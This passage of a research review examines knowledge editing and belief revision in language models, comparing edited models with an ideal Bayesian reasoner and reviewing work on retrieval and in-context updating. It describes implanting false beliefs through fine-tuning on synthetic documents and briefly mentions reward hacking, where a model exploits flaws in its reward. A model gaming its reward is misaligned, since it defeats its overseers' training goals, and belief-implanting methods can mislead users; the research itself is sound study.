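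Other researchers treat language models as databases. A database isn't itself expected to keep its contents consistent, so its builders are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues think RLHF makes this view and the simulator view harder to maintain, because it rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent. But they say nobody knows how far RLHF gives a model beliefs of its own. If an edit fails to spread to related facts, the editing method may be flawed, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or the model may still be reproducing its training text.

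Even if a model has a single set of beliefs, the usual way of editing it may not use any ability to revise them. Engineers often make no more than 20 to 40 small adjustments to the weights to make "Cowboy Carter" a more probable continuation of the prompt. Hase and colleagues doubt that this is belief revision. They argue that models never learned to revise beliefs as the world changed, because they were trained on fixed text and fixed human ratings. However, they mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources during fine-tuning, which could be the beginning of such an ability.

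Experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest a more hopeful answer. They fine-tuned a model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that supported a false claim, for example that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and found that claims implanted this way usually affected its work. A leading method that edits one short claim at a time did poorly.

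Training on documents can spread a new fact to a model's other answers, and it also uses next-token prediction. The problem may therefore have more to do with editing single sentences than with next-token prediction. But Slocum and colleagues only had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better. They didn't measure whether the edited model's confidence in related claims had changed by the right amount.

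Confidence poses a separate problem because a model can express it in two ways. It can give the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it can answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 100%. Suppose an engineer wants the model to be 95% confident. If she raises the probability of "Cowboy Carter" to 95%, the model may still say that it is 80% sure. If she instead makes it answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 95% sure of it" with a probability of 100%, then "Cowboy Carter" also gets a probability of 100%, and anyone who looks only at that number will think the model is certain.

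MAC is a proposal to measure a model's credence by its output probability of assent. If a model always answered "Yes, I am 80% sure", and "yes" counted as assent whatever came after it, MAC would assign the model a credence of 1. Hofweber and colleagues say that a speaker whose expressions of confidence don't match her credences arguably violates a coherence norm, so this model would seem irrational. But Hase and colleagues leave open the possibility that RLHF leads models to express their confidence in words instead of probabilities. In that case the model's credence could be 80%, as it says, and MAC would be measuring the wrong thing. This would be awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, because models trained with RLHF are among those they think can have beliefs.

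### Whether the Bayesian standard applies to models

The two papers seem to disagree about belief revision. Hase and colleagues treat Bayesian updating as the gold standard and respond to the open problems by building a testbed that compares edited models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Hofweber and colleagues don't think Bayesian updating is a norm for language models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. They also regard an edit as something an outsider does to the model, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model changed its belief rationally. If the model aims at truth, its beliefs ought to be coherent after the edit, but no norm governs how it came to hold them.

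An engineer wants much more from an edit than coherence. If an edit about Beyoncé's latest album also made the model believe that she was born in Norway, and all its other beliefs changed to match, the model would be coherent but the edit would be bad. In the example of the neighbour whose drive is empty, any credence that she is at home is coherent, as long as it and your credence that she is out add up to 1. To get the answer of 0.36, you also need a norm about how credences should change.

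The papers are compatible if the Bayesian standard is a goal for the engineer rather than an obligation on the model. This is an interpretation that neither paper states. A piano has no duty to be in tune, but a piano tuner still needs to know what the notes should be. Similarly, an engineer could want an edited model to have the credences of a Bayesian agent, even if the model has no obligation to update.

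Some of the wording supports this reading. Hase and colleagues say that we "may want" models to mimic Bayesian belief revision, and that people should be able to control individual beliefs in models. Hofweber and colleagues summarise the experiments as showing that present methods fall far short of an ideal Bayesian agent. But Hase writes in his *Research Statement* that the models themselves fall short of Bayesian reasoning. On the engineer's-goal reading, a failed edit shows only that the method is poor. The model is irrational only if it aims at truth and ends up incoherent.

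An engineer may also have other goals. If she removes someone's home address from a model, she doesn't want the model to work it out again from other facts, even though a good Bayesian would.

Hofweber and colleagues may also be too quick to conclude that models lack evidence. They say that people get evidence both from perception and from what others tell them, but they discuss only whether models can perceive. A chatbot reading a user's message is in at least a similar position to a person who has just heard some news. Hase told Filan that researchers don't yet know what models treat as evidence. He suggested giving a model more evidence for a hypothesis and seeing how its behaviour changes.

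*AGM-Bench* does something similar for full belief. It tests models on 2,400 artificial scenarios in which they receive new information that may contradict what they were told earlier. The seven models tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they changed more than necessary, including unrelated beliefs. Researchers can therefore compare a model's updates with rules for rational revision, but this does not show that the model is obliged to follow those rules. The test also concerns information that a model reads, so even if norms for updating apply there, they may not apply to edits of its weights.

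### Whether to edit facts into models at all

Pinter and Elhadad reject editing as a general way to keep a model's facts correct. Like Hofweber and colleagues, they hold that a model trained only to continue text is supposed to repeat common errors. They also think there are too many facts to keep up with. Wikidata, a public database, had more than 107 million notable entries in October 2023, and an engineer who chose which of them to update would introduce bias. A new answer is also the wrong remedy for some questions. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model might do better to challenge the question.

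Pinter and Elhadad would prefer to keep facts in an external store, such as a collection of documents, and have the model retrieve them as needed. Engineers could then correct a fact by updating the store, and the model could cite its source. Pinter and Elhadad admit that a model may still rely on what it learned in training, and they mention experiments in which GPT-3 often gave outdated answers even though it had received current information. They also accept that editing is useful for studying how models work.

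Hase and colleagues reply that editing is necessary, because models in use should learn new facts and people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. They say this could in future include beliefs about moral values and worthy goals. They don't show that retrieval would fail to meet these needs. Their case is stronger for removing information, since adding a document to an external store doesn't remove private or dangerous information from a model's weights. In his research statement, Hase describes removing information as an important application of editing.

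More recent work supports Pinter and Elhadad's critique of editing as a way to keep facts up to date. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) takes up the critique and proposes that models should reason over external text instead. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared methods that edit a model's parameters with a simple form of retrieval. Retrieval did better in every condition they tested, and the edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

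Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. A model's internal activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure how disruptive an edit is in each direction by dividing the change it causes by the usual size of the activity there. For example, a change of 0.01 makes little difference where the usual size is 10 (a ratio of 0.001), but it swamps the original activity where the usual size is 0.001 (a ratio of 10). In their measurements, a single edit could often produce ratios above 1 in many directions. The researchers don't assume that the directions with little activity are meaningful, so the ratios alone don't show that these disturbances cause the loss of ability.

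Retrieval also avoids some of the conceptual problems, because a document can come with a source and an explanation, which an ordinary edit lacks. But if a model retrieves a report that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is still unclear what probability it should assign to Obama being Canadian.

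## The experiments: edited models compared with an ideal Bayesian reasoner

If a chatbot fine-tuned for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be irrational, or it may have accurately learned the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues call this a conflict of norms, because the model is supposed both to be coherent and to match text written by many people who disagree with each other.

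They propose controlling the training text. If a model trained only on consistent text still contradicted itself, the text would not be the cause. Researchers can't do this with an ordinary model, because a web-sized body of text is too large to check for contradictions. Hase and colleagues therefore generated their own text and trained a new model on it from scratch. This also made it easier to work out what follows from a fact, since they could decide how the facts in their artificial world depend on one another.

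### An artificial world

Hase and colleagues took facts from Wikidata and arranged ten relations in five pairs. In each pair, an upstream fact makes certain downstream facts more likely. A person's place of education affects their occupation, so someone who attended a school of architecture is likely but not certain to be an architect. A person's place of birth affects their citizenship. The other pairs link a player's position to a team, a sport to a time zone, and a thing's type to its country. About a fifth of the facts depend on an upstream fact in this way, and the model has to memorise the rest.

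The researchers generated ten bare sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture", for each subject and relation. At least six of the ten give the true answer and the others may give a wrong one, so the text contradicts itself to a known extent. The researchers also added equally noisy sentences that label a claim true or false, and sentences with "and", "or" and "not", which are always labeled correctly.

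The finished text covers 100,000 true facts in 204 million tokens. The language model has 83 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After about five passes through the text, it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

### What the ideal reasoner would conclude

Hase and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which works mainly by counting, to the same text. Every possible answer starts with a count of 1, and each sentence that gives an answer adds 1 to that answer's count. The probability of an answer is its share of the total count.

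Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a woman could have attended school A, B or C, and ten sentences mention her school, six of them naming A and four naming B. The counts are then 7, 5 and 1, so the probability that she went to C is 1/13, or about 0.08. Now an engineer edits the language model to say that she went to C. The Bayesian model treats the edit as new evidence, with just enough weight to raise the probability of C to 0.95. If the weight is *w*, then

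(1 + *w*) / (13 + *w*) = 0.95

and *w* is 227. The edit counts for as much as 227 new sentences.

The new school should also affect what the model believes about her occupation. Say 60% of C's students become politicians, compared with 10% of students from A and B. The Bayesian model is still not certain where she studied, so it averages over the possibilities:

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575

Before the edit, the same calculation gave 1/13 × 0.6 + 12/13 × 0.1, or about 0.14. An edit that mentions only her school should therefore make the model about four times as confident that she is a politician. Some earlier tests checked consequences that follow from an edit with certainty. This test also covers consequences that are only probable and gives an exact figure for each.

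### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a small correction to the existing weights. They chose the smallest kind, a rank-1 correction, which is the product of one column and one row of numbers. A table of 512 by 2,048 weights has more than a million entries, but a rank-1 correction to it needs only 2,560 numbers. Other researchers had found LoRA competitive with specialised editing methods.

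The researchers built 5,000 test cases. In one, they edited the language model with the claim that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation in the artificial world should then change from Hollywood producer to politician, though with a probability of only 0.27. The model learned the new university but didn't update her occupation.

The table covers the edits that, like this one, should change the answer to a downstream question. Agreement is how often the language model's top answer matches the Bayesian model's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

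| Question | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The downstream fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another subject, same relation | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another subject, different relation | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits always changed their target and hardly affected other subjects, but they almost never produced the right downstream answer. The score fell from 97% to 1% because the correct answer changed and the model's answer apparently didn't, so the fall doesn't show that the model forgot people's occupations. A model unaffected by the edit would also score close to zero. Across all the edits, many of which don't change the correct downstream answer, agreement on downstream facts fell from 93% to 76%.

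Edits that corrected the language model's own mistakes did much better. They fixed every targeted mistake, and downstream agreement fell only from 100% to 97%. But this is an easier test, because such an edit matches the most frequent claim in the training text, so the Bayesian model changes little.

The language model was also logically inconsistent before and after editing. Hase and colleagues compared the probability it gave to a sentence's ending, such as "San Salvador University", with the probability it gave to "true" as the label for the whole sentence. These should be equal, but the average gap was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. An edit could make the model name the new university without making it label that claim true. The sum of its probabilities for a claim and its negation should be 1, but differed from 1 by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after.

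The average error was 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or", and editing did not change either figure. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of two claims to find what the model should believe about the claims joined by "and". If the probability that Coates went to San Salvador is 0.95 and the probability that Terry Bozeman went to De Paul University is 0.82, the probability that both are true is 0.78. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent, which the axioms of probability don't guarantee, but the assumption is reasonable for randomly chosen sentences.

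Hase and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how to test edits formally. Their small model memorised the sentences with "and", "or" and "not" but didn't seem to learn what the words mean, so its logical errors are weak evidence about models that have learned those meanings. They accept that edits to a larger model might spread better. They also tried only one editing method, which trained the model on a single short prompt at a time.

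The targets depend on the choice of Bayesian model. The one used in the experiments treats the occupations of Harvard graduates as no evidence about those of Yale graduates. A model that shared evidence between similar universities would give other probabilities, especially for universities with few graduates in the text. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the language model, though this could hardly explain a score of 1%. The Bayesian model receives evidence with a definite weight, whereas the edit raises the probability of one answer over 40 small adjustments, with no information about how strong the evidence is.

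### Whether the experiment tests rationality

The conclusion about editing is secure for this model and method, but what the experiment shows about rationality is less clear. The language model was only pre-trained, on text with deliberate errors. Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs must have truth as their standard, and by that criterion the model probably has no beliefs. An edit is technically fine-tuning, but it rewards one particular answer rather than truthfulness in general. Neither paper concludes that the model lacks beliefs, but if it does, it is arational and its incoherence violates no norm.

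The experiment therefore controls the training text but leaves out the fine-tuning that is supposed to make the norm apply. A better test would start with two copies of a model trained on the same inconsistent text. Researchers would fine-tune one copy for truthfulness and see whether it became more coherent than the other, including on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic about the experiment. They say the model's probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in the text, which "largely speaks in favor of rational norms being effective". But a model that only predicts text would do the same, and neither paper considers this objection. If six sentences in ten put Arthur Green at one university, a good predictor gives that university a probability of about 0.6. A rational reader who took the sentences as evidence might reach about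 the same figure.

You could separate the two explanations with text for which they predict different probabilities. For example, the text could label a claim true eight times in ten and its negation true six times in ten. A good predictor would give the two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, but coherent credences in a claim and its negation have to add up to 1. The text in the actual experiment doesn't create this conflict, because the sentences with "not" always have the correct label.

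The reported figures also give little support to the optimistic reading. Hase and colleagues matched the share of "true" labels to the noise in the plain sentences, so good prediction and coherence should each have kept the gap between the two small. The gap averaged 0.40 before any edit, and they conclude that the model does not follow the basic logic of probability.

### Other tests of changes to a model's weights

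Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson had published a similar experiment in 2023. According to Hase and colleagues, Betz and Richardson also trained models on an artificial language, but their world contained only a few things, ordered like the natural numbers. They compared a model's probabilities after new information with what its own earlier probabilities implied. A model can pass that test with absurd starting beliefs as long as it updates them properly. Hase and colleagues also test whether the probabilities fit the evidence in the training text.

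Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model with 70 billion parameters held false claims that they had implanted. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors about physics. In one test, the model estimated a quantity that depended only indirectly on the claim. For example, if cakes bake at 450°F, ovens may wear out sooner and bakeries may need larger maintenance budgets. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

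Models trained on artificial documents used most of the implanted claims in their estimates and defended them in debate. Models given a claim only in their prompt also used it, but often gave it up when challenged. Letting a smaller model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to claims implanted through documents.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the claims implanted through documents as true. They then trained a stricter probe to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, including implanted truths. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about slightly earlier events. The falsehoods it identified aren't necessarily claims the model disbelieves, because the probe may have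 picked up on quirks of wording in the artificial documents.

These results make it seem less likely that the 1% figure applies to every way of changing weights. Researchers could edit the model in the artificial world by training it on documents, then check whether its probabilities also moved by the right amount.

Later work gives some reasons for caution. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained on 200 to 500 documents per claim, with the claim stated in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still backed down when challenged over several turns, and it held its claims less firmly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the tests by Slocum and colleagues to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its reward is calculated.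 Learning to do this can lead a model to misbehave more widely, and training on artificial documents did not prevent it.

### Tests of updating within a conversation

Other experiments give models new information in a prompt without changing their weights. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Sohaib Imran and colleagues used short texts about topics such as novelists. They measured how many times more probable a remark like "I prefer reading social observers" was if the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, reading the remark should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by the same factor.

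The researchers compared the expected changes with the actual ones, on a logarithmic scale, in 6,460 cases for each model. The correlation was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. It rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are large enough, and in every model they were too small. The slope of actual against expected changes was 0.48 for the Qwen model, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 would typically multiply them by about 8^0.48, or 2.7.

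*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports a worse failure, in which models' probabilities were often less accurate after they updated on extra information than before. Many of the models' bets on prediction markets also went against the probabilities they had given.

Newer models do much better if they can reason before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each model is given the exact probability of each result for each class. It chooses experiments, reads the results and assigns a probability to each class. Without reasoning, all five models tested put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three that supported it came close to the exact Bayesian answer, and one, Gemma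 4 31B, matched the ideal agent.

In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly until the researchers let it run code. It then wrote a suitable simulation and also matched the ideal agent. The protein test supplies all the relevant probabilities, so it shows mainly that a model can recognise and solve a problem in Bayesian statistics. Filbry and colleagues also used the game of twenty questions, comparing a model's conclusions with its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

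In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a study published by Apple, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others followed a learned rule of thumb and often did better on practical tasks. The researchers infer that the models' initial probabilities are inaccurate. Exact updating preserves these errors, while a rule of thumb may happen to compensate for them. An engineer who wants accurate answers therefore has to check both the model's initial probabilities and its updates.

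Models also revise their beliefs less well over long sequences of new information. *AGM-Bench* found that after repeated revisions, models kept claims they should have withdrawn and withdrew others that the new information didn't affect. Models trained to reason were better at a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the correlation measure from the study of novelists to games and found that updating became less Bayesian over long interactions. In the early rounds, the beliefs measured inside a model followed Bayes' theorem better than the beliefs it stated.

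Models that give consistent probabilities within one conversation may not do so across separate ones. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching various review scores, and looked for sets of answers that would allow a Dutch book. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models broke most of the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation that all their answers draw on. An edit to the weights has to keep answers consistent across conversations, because a user may ask about Coates's occupation in a conversation that never mentions where she studied.
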